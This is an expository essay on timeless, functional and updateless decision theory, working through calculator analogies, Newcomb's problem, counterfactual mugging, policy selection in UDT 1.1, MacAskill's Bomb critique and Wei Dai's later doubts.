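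These calculations assume the Markov condition. Each node depends on its direct causes and on background factors that the diagram omits, and the condition requires the omitted factors of different nodes to be independent. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one in a sealed envelope to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a helper rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. A diagram without the first roll treats the two sums as unrelated, so it gives a 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144 chance of a 10 in Mongolia and a 4 on Neptune. This can't happen, because a sum of 10 needs at least a 4 in the envelope and a sum of 4 needs at most a 3. To correct the diagram, you add a node for the first roll with an arrow to each sum. Once you know that roll, neither sum gives any information about the other.

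### Two distant calculators

Yudkowsky then replaces the dice with two calculators, again in Mongolia and on Neptune. Both are about to compute 678 × 987 and display the answer, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them before they do. You have inspected both transistor by transistor and concluded that they will multiply correctly. You haven't worked out the answer, but a trustworthy source says it is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

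An ordinary causal diagram has a node for the factory that made the machines, an arrow from it to each machine, and an arrow from each machine to its display. Since you have already observed both machines completely, this diagram makes the displays independent. You know, however, that they will agree:

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Ordinary diagram | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
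| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

The error would cost you money. By the ordinary diagram, a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 is worth $25, but you shouldn't pay even 10 cents for it. A ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168 is worth buying for $2, because exactly one of those things will happen. By the ordinary diagram, it has only a 75% chance of paying, so it would be worth less than $1.58.

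The Markov condition has failed, as it did with the envelopes. A complete inspection of the envelopes and dice would have removed any correlation between the sums. But you have already inspected the calculators completely, and their displays are still correlated for you because you don't know the result of the arithmetic. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that already follows from what you know.

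The solution is to add a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. You can't observe this node directly, but you can infer its value, 669,186, from either display, from a pocket calculator, or by working it out on paper. Once you know the value, the only remaining uncertainty is about accidents such as a cosmic ray hitting a transistor, and those are independent. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* adds that evidence also passes up the arrows in the usual way. If three slightly unreliable calculators compute 123 × 456, and two show 56,088 while one shows 56,086, you conclude that the answer is probably 56,088.

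The node represents something you don't know, and that kind of ignorance follows the same rules as ignorance of a common cause. Yudkowsky warns that the new arrows don't mean arithmetic physically changes the displays.

Yudkowsky argues that people have to act on questions like what 678 × 987 equals, even though some statisticians would object that it is a fixed number and so has no probability of being anything. Suppose you must choose between being shot if the answer is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication picks the first, which amounts to treating the chance that the answer is 669186 as less than 15/16. Yudkowsky gives no general method for assigning these probabilities, and says that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

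### The agent's decision as a node

In Pearl's diagrams, an intervention comes from outside. The experimenter sets a variable, and the diagram doesn't include her reasons for setting it that way. This is fine if her reasons are unrelated to the other variables in the diagram, but that is rarely true of people's decisions. An experimenter who wets the sidewalk whenever she feels like it will probably wait until the rain stops, and her results will then show a false link between wetting sidewalks and dry weather. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments by coin toss to avoid false links of this kind.

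Yudkowsky argues that because decisions have causes, an accurate diagram should have arrows into the agent's decision, even when the agent is diagramming herself. If her decision process runs in two places, the argument about the calculators also applies. Someone could inspect both places completely and not know what the process will conclude, but still be certain that it will conclude the same thing in both. So the diagram needs a node for the output of the decision computation, with an arrow to each place where the computation runs. Yudkowsky calls this a timeless decision diagram.

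Such a diagram doesn't commit anyone to TDT. It only gives probabilities, and a causal decision theorist could use it to predict other people.

### The procedure

TDT also needs a rule for using the diagram to choose. In outline, the agent does the following:

1. She draws a timeless decision diagram of her situation, with a node for the output of the computation she is now running, and fills in what she knows, including the initial state of that computation.
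2. For each possible output, she sets the node to that output, follows the arrows to everything that depends on it, and works out the expected utility.
3. She returns the output with the highest expected utility.

In the notation used for the older rules, this is

TDT: value of an output = Σ P(outcome | do(this computation gives that output)) × U(outcome)

The TDT formula differs from the CDT formula only in applying "do" to the result of the computation instead of the physical act. The act then follows from that result, as does everything else that depends on it.

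The agent fills in the initial state because her upbringing, genes and mood help determine which computation she runs. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, once she has taken that state as given, her choice carries no further news about those background causes. (Yudkowsky later relies on a related idea in his chewing-gum version of the smoking lesion.)

The formula refers to the computation that is evaluating it. The agent can refer to her own computation by quining, as a program refers to its own code. This doesn't lead to an endless regress, because she supposes an output and works out what follows, instead of running the whole computation again inside itself to find out what it will return.

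### Newcomb's problem with a copied agent

Yudkowsky works through Newcomb's problem with an agent named Andy, a mind running on a computer in surroundings that can be reproduced exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy and play it a recorded announcement that they have already filled the opaque box or left it empty. They then fill the box or leave it empty depending on what the copy chooses. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and makes his choice.

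The diagram has a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's choice at 8 a.m. The copy's choice has an arrow to the contents of the box, and the payoff depends on the contents and on what Andy takes. Andy goes through the two possible outputs:

| Output of the computation | Copy takes | Opaque box | Andy takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
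| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The first output is better, so the computation returns "one box", both at 8 a.m. and in the earlier simulation. Andy leaves with a million dollars, although nothing he does at 8 a.m. affects the box.

If Andy followed CDT, he would hold the copy's choice fixed and so consider cases in which they choose differently. Yudkowsky regards this as the same mistake as imagining that 678 × 987 is 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

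He illustrates the loss with an extra button that takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet, which pays $500 if the opaque box is full. Suppose the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, so a causal agent who hasn't yet decided what to do thinks it is 63% likely to be full now. The agent values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 and presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both boxes and left the opaque box empty, so the agent loses the $100. A causal agent can avoid this by working out in advance that he will take both boxes, but then he has to predict his own choice before he can evaluate it correctly.

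Andy also imagines something impossible, because his computation is deterministic. If it returns "one box", it could no more have returned "both boxes" than 678 × 987 could have been 669168. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says that a causal agent imagines cases he could already recognize as impossible, while Andy imagines cases he doesn't *yet* know to be impossible. As long as Andy thinks there is even a tiny chance that more thought will change his mind, he doesn't know his own output as a logical fact.

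Yudkowsky also claims that TDT's predictions are testable in a way that CDT's aren't. A TDT agent who takes both boxes once, out of curiosity, will get the $1,000 that the theory predicted for that choice. A CDT agent who tries taking one box will find a million dollars, even though his calculation implied that the box's contents had nothing to do with his choice. The causal theorist has in mind a different experiment, in which something the predictor didn't foresee presses the one-box button for an agent who was going to take both boxes. That agent gets nothing. Both sides correctly predict the results of both experiments but disagree about which one resembles a decision, so neither experiment can settle the dispute.

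The word "timeless" reflects Yudkowsky's proposal to ask what a decision determines rather than what it changes. He discusses a version of Newcomb's problem by the writer Martin Gardner in which the second box holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. The player gets a million dollars if the number is prime, and the predictor has picked a prime only if she expects the player to take one box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that nobody can change their own decision either, since it only ever has one value. An outcome can be fixed in advance and still depend on the decision, if the decision is part of what fixes it.

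### What the 2010 paper leaves undone

Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words and postpones the formal version because he wants to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it supposing she had decided on it. The paper ends without the extra steps or the formal algorithm. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is more explicit, but it assumes a correct diagram, and Yudkowsky says there that he has no complete account of how to draw one. The gaps include computations that are only uncertainly correlated and computations that reason about others without simulating them.

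Andy's predictor avoids these gaps by running an exact copy. A more realistic predictor would take shortcuts. Yudkowsky compares this to the boy Gauss, who saw at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050, without adding them one by one. If the predictor's shortcut *provably* gives the same answer as Andy, a single node can represent both. But suppose the predictor simulates a million Andys in rooms with walls of various colors, none of them green like the real Andy's, and 999 in every 1,000 take one box. The real Andy will very probably do the same, because the color of the walls gives him no reason to choose either way, but the simulations don't prove that he will.

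For such cases Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the node for Andy's computation to the prediction and assigns it a probability. If the prediction is right 999 times in 1,000 whichever way Andy chooses, taking one box has an expected value of $999,000 and taking both has an expected value of $2,000, so the advice is still to take one box. He points the arrow this way because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not change Andy. He admits that this reasoning is "somewhat ad-hoc", and says the method will have to be abandoned if it ever leads an agent to take seriously a situation she could know to be impossible.

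Yudkowsky thinks the deeper problem is that causal networks are poorly suited to mathematics. Suppose that A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, each with some chance of failure. Knowing A then leaves you unsure about D, and learning whether C happened tells you more. But if A *implies* B, B implies C and C implies D, knowing A is enough to know D, and learning B or C adds nothing. Causal networks are designed for the first kind of chain, so they represent the second clumsily. Yudkowsky leaves freeing decision theory from causal networks to later work.

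A commenter on the 2009 summary found a different kind of limit. Suppose you submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against TDT programs that can't rewrite themselves. They have read your program's code, but in any given game they assign equal probability to facing it and to facing another TDT program. Each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. If you submit a CDT program, a TDT opponent calculates that cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, while defecting is worth 1 because the other TDT program would defect too. It therefore cooperates. Your CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would have got 5.

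So even an agent who follows TDT should submit a program that doesn't follow it. Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which other agents respond to what you decide, whereas these opponents respond to *how your decision depends on theirs*. The game is therefore outside the class of problems for which he claimed TDT was stable, and he listed such problems as open.

### What counts as the same computation

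A TDT agent treats another process's output as varying with her own if both run the same computation, and holds it fixed if their computations are unrelated. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, a diagram with a single node for both players favors cooperating, while one with two unconnected nodes favors defecting. The objection is that no fact about the players determines which diagram is correct.

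A physical description of a calculator mentions voltages, not numbers. To say that it multiplies, we have to match its physical states with numbers, and there is more than one way to do this. Suppose a calculator displays its answers backwards, so that for 678 × 987 it shows 681966 instead of 669186. We could say that it computes the product and writes it from right to left, or that it computes a different function, the product with its digits reversed. No measurement of the circuits would show which description is right. For people, we also have to decide how much detail the computation includes. Nearly everyone runs the same computation if we describe it only as "do whatever seems best", but no two people do if we include every neuron.

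Yudkowsky usefully distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. An algorithm, such as multiplication, is a template that gives different outputs for different inputs. A computation, such as 678 × 987, has all its inputs filled in and so has only one output. But he doesn't apply this distinction strictly. He treats "should Mary chew gum, to do best by Mary?" and "should Norman chew gum, to do best by Norman?" as in a sense the same computation, because each person could replace the name with "I". By his own definition the two have different inputs, and replacing the names with "I" is a choice about how to describe them.

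A stronger reply is that TDT doesn't need a fact about whether two machines run the same computation. The diagram has to give the right probabilities, and it can do so whether or not we describe the backwards calculator as running the same computation as an ordinary one. You draw a node for the product, with an arrow to each display, and note that one machine shows the digits in reverse. Yudkowsky already allows one node to stand for two different computations if the output of each implies the output of the other, as with Gauss and his teacher. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that an agent and her predictor can be like two calculators of different design. They take no position on whether computations exist as abstract objects, and mention such objects only to make the theory easier to explain.

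This deals with the backwards calculator, since an agent can ask whether one output would still give information about the other after a full inspection of both machines. It works less well for people, because nobody can inspect two people completely. If two colleagues usually make the same choices, they may be reasoning alike, or they may just have had the same teacher, and TDT treats these cases differently. The agent also needs to know what would change if her choice did, and a correlation alone doesn't show this. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with a clear example, though it isn't a general test. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, but if someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

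Schwarz raises a related difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks whether an agent who imagines her decision rule giving a different answer to one problem than it actually gives may hold fixed its answers to *other* problems. If she may not, she could choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. If she may, we have to specify where one problem ends and the next begins, which again raises the question of how much detail to include.

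The objection therefore shows that TDT gives definite advice only when the diagram is already settled, not that the theory is incoherent. CDT also needs a diagram, and people disagree about causes too. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that while Pearl has explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, nobody had done the same for the wider structure their theory needs.

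### Functional decision theory as a restatement

FDT keeps the central idea of TDT but states it in more general terms. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case. If a clerk in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. They define FDT as the theory that uses subjunctive dependence the way CDT uses causal dependence.

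Their formula supplies part of what was left for later in the 2010 paper. The agent starts with a probability distribution, a graph of what depends on what, and her observations. She finds the variable that represents FDT's output for these inputs. She then uses "do" to set this variable to each possible act in turn, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same expected payoffs as EDT. The calculation is TDT's, with the arrow to an imperfect predictor included in the graph from the start.

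Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to do without the graph. They consider an operator that would suppose any given logical sentence true and update everything else to match, but they don't know how to define one. So they require someone to supply the graph, and they describe how to infer it from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Schwarz doubts that the supposition makes sense. If a function gives one output, the claim that it gives another is mathematically false, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the agent reasons as mathematicians do when they refute an assumption, she could conclude both that taking both boxes would leave the second box empty and that it would leave a million dollars in it. He adds that her probabilities would become incoherent, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic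 rules out.

Yudkowsky and Soares had answered part of this in advance. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, since she only has to ask how things such as a prediction of her act would differ if her function gave another output. These points make it plausible that such reasoning can be useful, but they don't provide rules for it, and Schwarz complains that a decision theory should provide them.

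Schwarz suggests that the agent might instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem, which involves nothing impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor studied her actual function. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the new one, so she would again be supposing something false about what a fixed function does. Schwarz's version may avoid this problem if the predictor examines her character. It is harder to see how it would help with a twin, whose character is a separate fact from her own.

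FDT also treats evidence differently from CDT. When a CDT agent observes something, she updates her probabilities and then compares acts. An FDT agent instead changes which variable she applies "do" to, from the output of her function given the old observations to its output given the new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write as if she picks a single act, but they say that in their preferred version she picks a whole policy. That version goes beyond TDT by adopting a change Dai made in 2009. Yudkowsky thought at the time that this change might solve one of the problems TDT had left open.

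## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy before the evidence

Dai proposed UDT in August 2009, when Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) combined ideas from LessWrong discussions with some new ones. The name "updateless" came later and refers to an agent who doesn't update her beliefs before choosing.

### The design

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that can read its own source code, S. The algorithm receives a string of symbols, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return another string, Y, as its decision. It can't find Y by simply running S, because the question is what S should be.

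Dai starts by asking what would follow if S returned the string Y on input X. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y, and someone who understood the program could trace what it did next. The choice of Y also has consequences for programs that don't contain S but use a different routine that always gives the same output, gives only the first symbol of S's output, or matches S on some inputs. TDT represents such links with arrows from a computation's node, while Dai's algorithm reasons about the programs directly, without a diagram.

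The physical world is one more program, which runs S somewhere inside it. An agent usually doesn't know which program describes her world, so Dai gives her a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each has an execution history, a full record of what happens when it runs. Her utility function applies to a set of histories, one for each program. In the simplest case, she values what happens in each program separately and gives each program a weight, which acts as the prior probability that she lives in that world.

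She also needs to know how her output would affect the histories. This is a mathematical question, and she will often be unable to answer it with certainty. Dai therefore assumes that she has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the possible histories for each output she might give. (A later version of UDT replaces it with a search for proofs.) In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the rule is

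UDT 1.0: value of output Y on input X = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a set of histories, one for each world program, and the sum covers every such set. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. The algorithm computes the sum for every possible Y and returns the Y with the highest sum.

The formula includes X because the agent has to know which calls to S she is deciding. Receiving X doesn't remove any program from the list, so worlds in which she never sees X keep their original weight.

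Dai left two large problems open. The first is how the mathematical intuition works. Dai calls even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. The second is how to translate preferences about people and things into preferences about how a program runs.

### How ordinary learning survives

To show that an agent who never updates can still learn, Dai describes an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacing them, and before each draw the agent states a probability *q* that the next ball is red. She scores log *q* if it is red and log(1 − *q*) if it is white, so she does best on average by stating the true chance. The world program covers all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out, with equal weight. Before each draw, it calls S with the colors drawn so far as its input.

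Suppose the first ball was red. An agent who updates notes that four of the nine remaining balls are red and answers 4/9. A UDT agent asks which answer to the input "red" gives the best average score over *all* the orders. In half of them the first ball is white, so the program never calls S with the input "red" and her answer makes no difference. In the other half, the second ball is red in 806,400 orders and white in 1,008,000. The part of her total score that depends on this answer is therefore

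806,400 × log *q* + 1,008,000 × log(1 − *q*)

This is highest when *q* = 806,400 / 1,814,400, which is 4/9.

Updating would have discarded the orders that begin with white and doubled the weight of the rest. Doubling every weight doesn't change which answer is best, so the agent can skip that step. The same argument works whenever her answer to X makes no difference in the worlds where she doesn't receive X. Soares and Fallenstein say that acting on one's updated beliefs is usually the best policy. An agent who chooses policies can adopt that one when it is best and a different one when it isn't, which updating doesn't always allow.

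### Counterfactual mugging

The two approaches come apart when something in one world depends on what the agent would do in another. The standard example is from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor whom you know to be honest and reliable tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 when asked after heads. The coin landed heads, and the predictor now asks you for $100. (Nesov has the coin the other way round. Heads is the unlucky side here because Dai's program has it that way.)

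Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You hadn't heard of the arrangement before the toss, so you couldn't have committed to paying, and you will never meet the predictor again. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic, so you can't justify paying by saying that another version of you gets the money in another quantum branch.

Dai models the case with a short world program. Slightly simplified, it is:

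```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is heads and S("heads") is "pay":
        subtract 100 from balance
    if coin is tails and predict(S, "heads") is "pay":
        add 10,000 to balance
```

The agent gives each side of the coin a weight of one half. If utility is the same as dollars and the prediction is always right, her two possible outputs compare as follows:

| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
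|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

She pays, because paying earns her $4,950 more on average. When the coin lands tails, the program never calls S with the input "heads", but it runs a predictor that computes what S would return on that input. Her answer therefore affects the outcome in a world where nobody asks her the question, which never happens with the urn.

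The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Let *a* be the probability that it predicts payment if she would pay, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment if she would refuse. Paying costs her $100 in one world and gains her an average of $10,000 × (*a* − *b*) in the other, so paying is the better output whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes an agent who thinks of herself as all her copies at once. Learning how the coin landed tells her which copy's action to carry out, but she still gives the other world as much weight as before.

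People sometimes choose this way without any theory. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024) gives the example of the researcher Scott Garrabrant playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the players who are secretly werewolves. Garrabrant refuses to say which side he is on, even when he is a villager and the truth would help him. If he answered only as a villager, his silence as a werewolf would give him away, and if he lied as a werewolf, a good judge of lies would catch him.

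The same post describes Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver who can predict her behavior will take her to town only if she will pay $10,000 on arrival. By then she is safe and gains nothing more by paying, but people who would refuse at that point never leave the desert. Many readers find it easier to accept paying here than in counterfactual mugging. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, while the person who hands over $100 after heads gets nothing for it in the actual world.

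A symmetric version of the mugging removes this difference. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 better off either way, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. This is a good argument for taking account of what you would have done in the other case, but a weaker one for paying in Nesov's original, where the person who pays never receives the money.

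### Why the other rules refuse

A CDT agent who has seen heads refuses because the only effect of paying is the loss of $100.

An EDT agent also refuses to pay. She has already conditioned on heads, so her probability for tails is zero. Paying would be evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, but that prediction affects her payoff only after tails, so she expects to be $100 poorer if she pays.

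TDT's failure is less obvious, because a TDT agent does treat the prediction as depending on her computation. But she also fills in the diagram with what she knows before she compares outputs, and she knows that the coin landed heads. Setting her output to "pay" changes the prediction in her diagram, but the payoff from that prediction stays at zero.

Both the EDT agent and the TDT agent would have agreed to pay if asked before seeing the coin, because agreeing was then worth $4,950 on average under either rule. So neither rule is stable under reflection here. A CDT agent would agree only if asked before the predictor had examined her.

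An agent who updates has one way to reach UDT's answer. If the predictor works by running a detailed simulation, an agent who sees heads may wonder whether she is the simulation. If she is, her choice determines whether the real person receives $10,000. This can be enough to make her pay, even under CDT, provided she cares about the real person's money. The argument doesn't help if the predictor can foresee her choice without creating anyone who could wonder whether she is simulated.

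A reader of Nesov's post raised a different worry by inventing a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Suppose that before meeting either, you assign probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Nesov's predictor. On average, being a payer gains you $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and being a refuser gains you $10,000 × *p*, so you should be a payer only if *p* is below about 33%.

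An agent facing Nesov's predictor knows that she hasn't met No-mega. An agent who updates would drop No-mega from the calculation, but a UDT agent keeps it in at its original weight. Her decision can therefore depend on how likely she once thought she was to meet No-mega, even though she now knows she hasn't. This doesn't make the rule inconsistent, but it makes the choice of prior matter a great deal, and there is no obvious moment at which a person held her "original" beliefs.

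### Two copies and two letters

In the urn example, Dai suggested that S could try many random functions from histories to predictions and see which scored best. This method searches over whole policies, whereas the UDT 1.0 formula picks an output for one input at a time. Dai had assumed that both would give the same outputs, because the agent accounts for the logical correlations between different runs of her algorithm. In February 2010 Dai reported an apparent counterexample.

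Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose the letter A or B without communicating with the other. Both win $10 if they choose different letters, and nothing otherwise.

Under UDT 1.0, the copy that receives the input "1" compares returning A with returning B on that input, and the result depends on what S returns on the input "2". If its mathematical intuition gives the other copy an even chance of choosing either letter, A and B are both worth $5. If the intuition predicts that the other copy will choose the same letter, both are worth nothing. A and B tie in either case, and the other copy faces the same tie. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and lose.

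Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, has the agent set her input aside and compare complete policies. Here there are four:

| Letter on input "1" | Letter on input "2" | Each copy wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but this tie is harmless. Neither copy has used its number yet, so both run exactly the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. If they choose the policy in the second row, copy 1 looks up its number and picks A, and copy 2 looks up its own and picks B.

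McAllister states the general rule by replacing the input and output in the earlier formula with a function *f* from inputs to outputs:

UDT 1.1: value of policy *f* = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value and returns *f*\*(X) when she receives input X. In principle she needs to do this calculation only once, because it doesn't depend on X.

UDT 1.0 can also fail where there is no tie to break. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20. The experimenter also predicts what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ. Let *r* be the probability she gives to choosing $20 in the other case, and suppose her mathematical intuition gives the same *r* whatever she chooses now. Then her expected payoff in dollars is 20 × *r* for choosing $20 and 10 × (1 − *r*)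 for choosing $10, so she takes the $10 if *r* is less than 1/3. An agent who compares policies chooses "always $20", which pays $20, because "always $10" pays $10 and the two policies that vary with the coin pay nothing.

*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* explains the problem in terms of game theory, treating the agent in each possible situation as a separate player, where all the players want the same thing. Each player may make the best choice given what the others do, yet they may all do badly, as when everyone takes $10 because everyone else does. An agent with a better mathematical intuition might recognize that the choices are linked and avoid this particular failure. UDT 1.1 doesn't have to rely on that, because it evaluates the choices jointly.

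### The price of a complete policy

The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* considers an agent who receives an observation at each step and then acts, so a policy must specify an action for every possible history of observations. With two possible observations, two possible actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 histories shorter than ten observations, and therefore 2 to the power 1,023 policies, or roughly a 1 followed by 308 zeros.

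No search method avoids this in general. For any policy, there is a possible environment that rewards an agent who follows it exactly and punishes every departure. An agent who allows for every such environment can't rule out a policy without considering it. To skip any policies, we have to restrict the kinds of environment the agent might face.

Besides computing power, UDT 1.1 requires a good prior. An agent who updates can start with rough beliefs and correct them through experience. A UDT 1.1 agent evaluates policies using only her prior, so it must already contain good information about which predictors exist, how accurate they are and what they respond to. The formula defines the best choice given such a prior but doesn't specify how to get one.

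### A loss the agent can see coming

In counterfactual mugging the agent knowingly gives up $100. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a problem in which the agent's life is at stake. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would choose. It put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise left it out. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. According to a note, it predicted that you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behavior again.

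MacAskill argues that FDT recommends taking Left, and the same reasoning applies to UDT. An agent whose policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb will almost certainly never see one, so under the prior she has only a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. A policy of taking Right would almost certainly cost her $100. The first policy is therefore better unless burning to death is as bad as losing more than $10²⁶.

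But you can already see the bomb. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's outcome should take the act with the highest utility. Taking Right costs $100 and taking Left kills you, so a theory that recommends Left violates the principle. MacAskill expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a similar but milder complaint, that FDT has an agent ignore money she can see in the box.

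One reply is that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. Suppose it saw no bomb. The prediction then depends only on what you would do if you saw no bomb, and the best policy is to take Left if there is no bomb and Right if there is one. This policy saves the $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, and in that one case you pay $100 and live. UDT 1.1 therefore recommends Right when you see the bomb, as MacAskill thinks it should.

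The objection works only if the simulation saw a bomb and a note just like yours, so that you can't tell from what you see whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you are going to take Left, you are almost certainly the simulation, because the real person hardly ever sees a bomb, and your choice keeps the bomb out of the real person's box. But someone who cares only about herself should take Right. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so nothing she does matters to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. UDT can't represent her preferences, because its utility function applies to histories of whole worlds and doesn't mark which person in a history is "me".

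Defenders of the updateless view also compare MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who has lost a very good bet. The bet was worth making even though it lost. The comparison is fair to the policy, but it misses part of the objection, because the person in front of the boxes can still choose to live, while the gambler has no decision left to make. A defender has to add that someone who would choose to live at this point was never following the policy that made the bomb so unlikely. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) makes this argument, starting from the premise that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure.

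Both sides accept the same numbers but disagree about what a decision theory should evaluate. MacAskill objects that when Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT earns more utility, they don't distinguish between evaluating acts, agents and decision procedures. One can consistently say that a disposition to take Left is best and that taking Right is still the correct act once the agent sees the bomb. Yudkowsky and Dai wanted a theory in which the best act is always the one the best policy prescribes, so they can't accept both claims. The Bomb case shows how badly an agent who follows the best policy can fare in an extremely rare situation. This seems a serious objection to UDT as a theory of what a self-interested person should do, but a much weaker one to designing an agent in advance to follow UDT, since the designer would also be choosing by the prior.

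### Dai's later doubts

Dai came to see UDT more as a way of uncovering problems than as a solution. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai 2023) suggests that MIRI may have made a mistake in presenting FDT as a clear advance. Dai thinks academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought had turned one major open problem into many. Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track.

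The first problem on Dai's list, which the selfish person in the Bomb case illustrates, is that values that refer to "me" are unstable under reflection. Suppose someone will copy you tonight, and tomorrow one of the two resulting people will choose between $10 for herself and $100 for the other. Today you would want her to choose the $100, since you have no reason to favor either successor, but tomorrow, if she is selfish, she will take the $10. UDT avoids this conflict by excluding selfish values of this sort, but people seem to have them.

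A second problem concerns mathematical facts. Suppose Nesov's predictor uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is even. While you don't know the digit, you would want to be someone who pays. But if your mathematical intuition is good enough to calculate that the digit is even, it will assign no probability to the world in which you win, and under UDT as Dai first described it, you will refuse. So you ignore what you observe when you evaluate your options, but still use what you calculate. The obvious remedy is to choose a policy before doing much mathematics, but then you may know too little to tell what your policies would lead to. Dai says it is unclear how to make this idea work.

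The order in which agents think also matters because if one agent can commit to a demand before another has thought the matter through, the second may have to give way. Each therefore has an incentive to commit early and think later. Dai calls this the commitment races problem and notes that it extends to "logical time", where order depends on who reasons about whom first, not on clock time.

The list also includes the advantage a few hidden CDT agents have when playing the prisoner's dilemma in a population of TDT or UDT agents. More generally, Dai finds game theory among UDT agents more confusing than anything CDT agents face.

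Other items concern parts of the 2009 design. Philosophers disagree about what probability an agent who knows she has several copies should give to being a particular one. In UDT, their answers become different preferences about how much each copy's world matters. Dai asks whether that is correct, and where such preferences would come from. The design also assumes that the agent can read her own source code and treat her correlation with other agents as a well-defined mathematical question. People can't do this, and Dai doesn't know how they should reason about such correlations instead. Nobody has settled how to define what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output, or whether to use a counterfactual or an ordinary conditional to express it.

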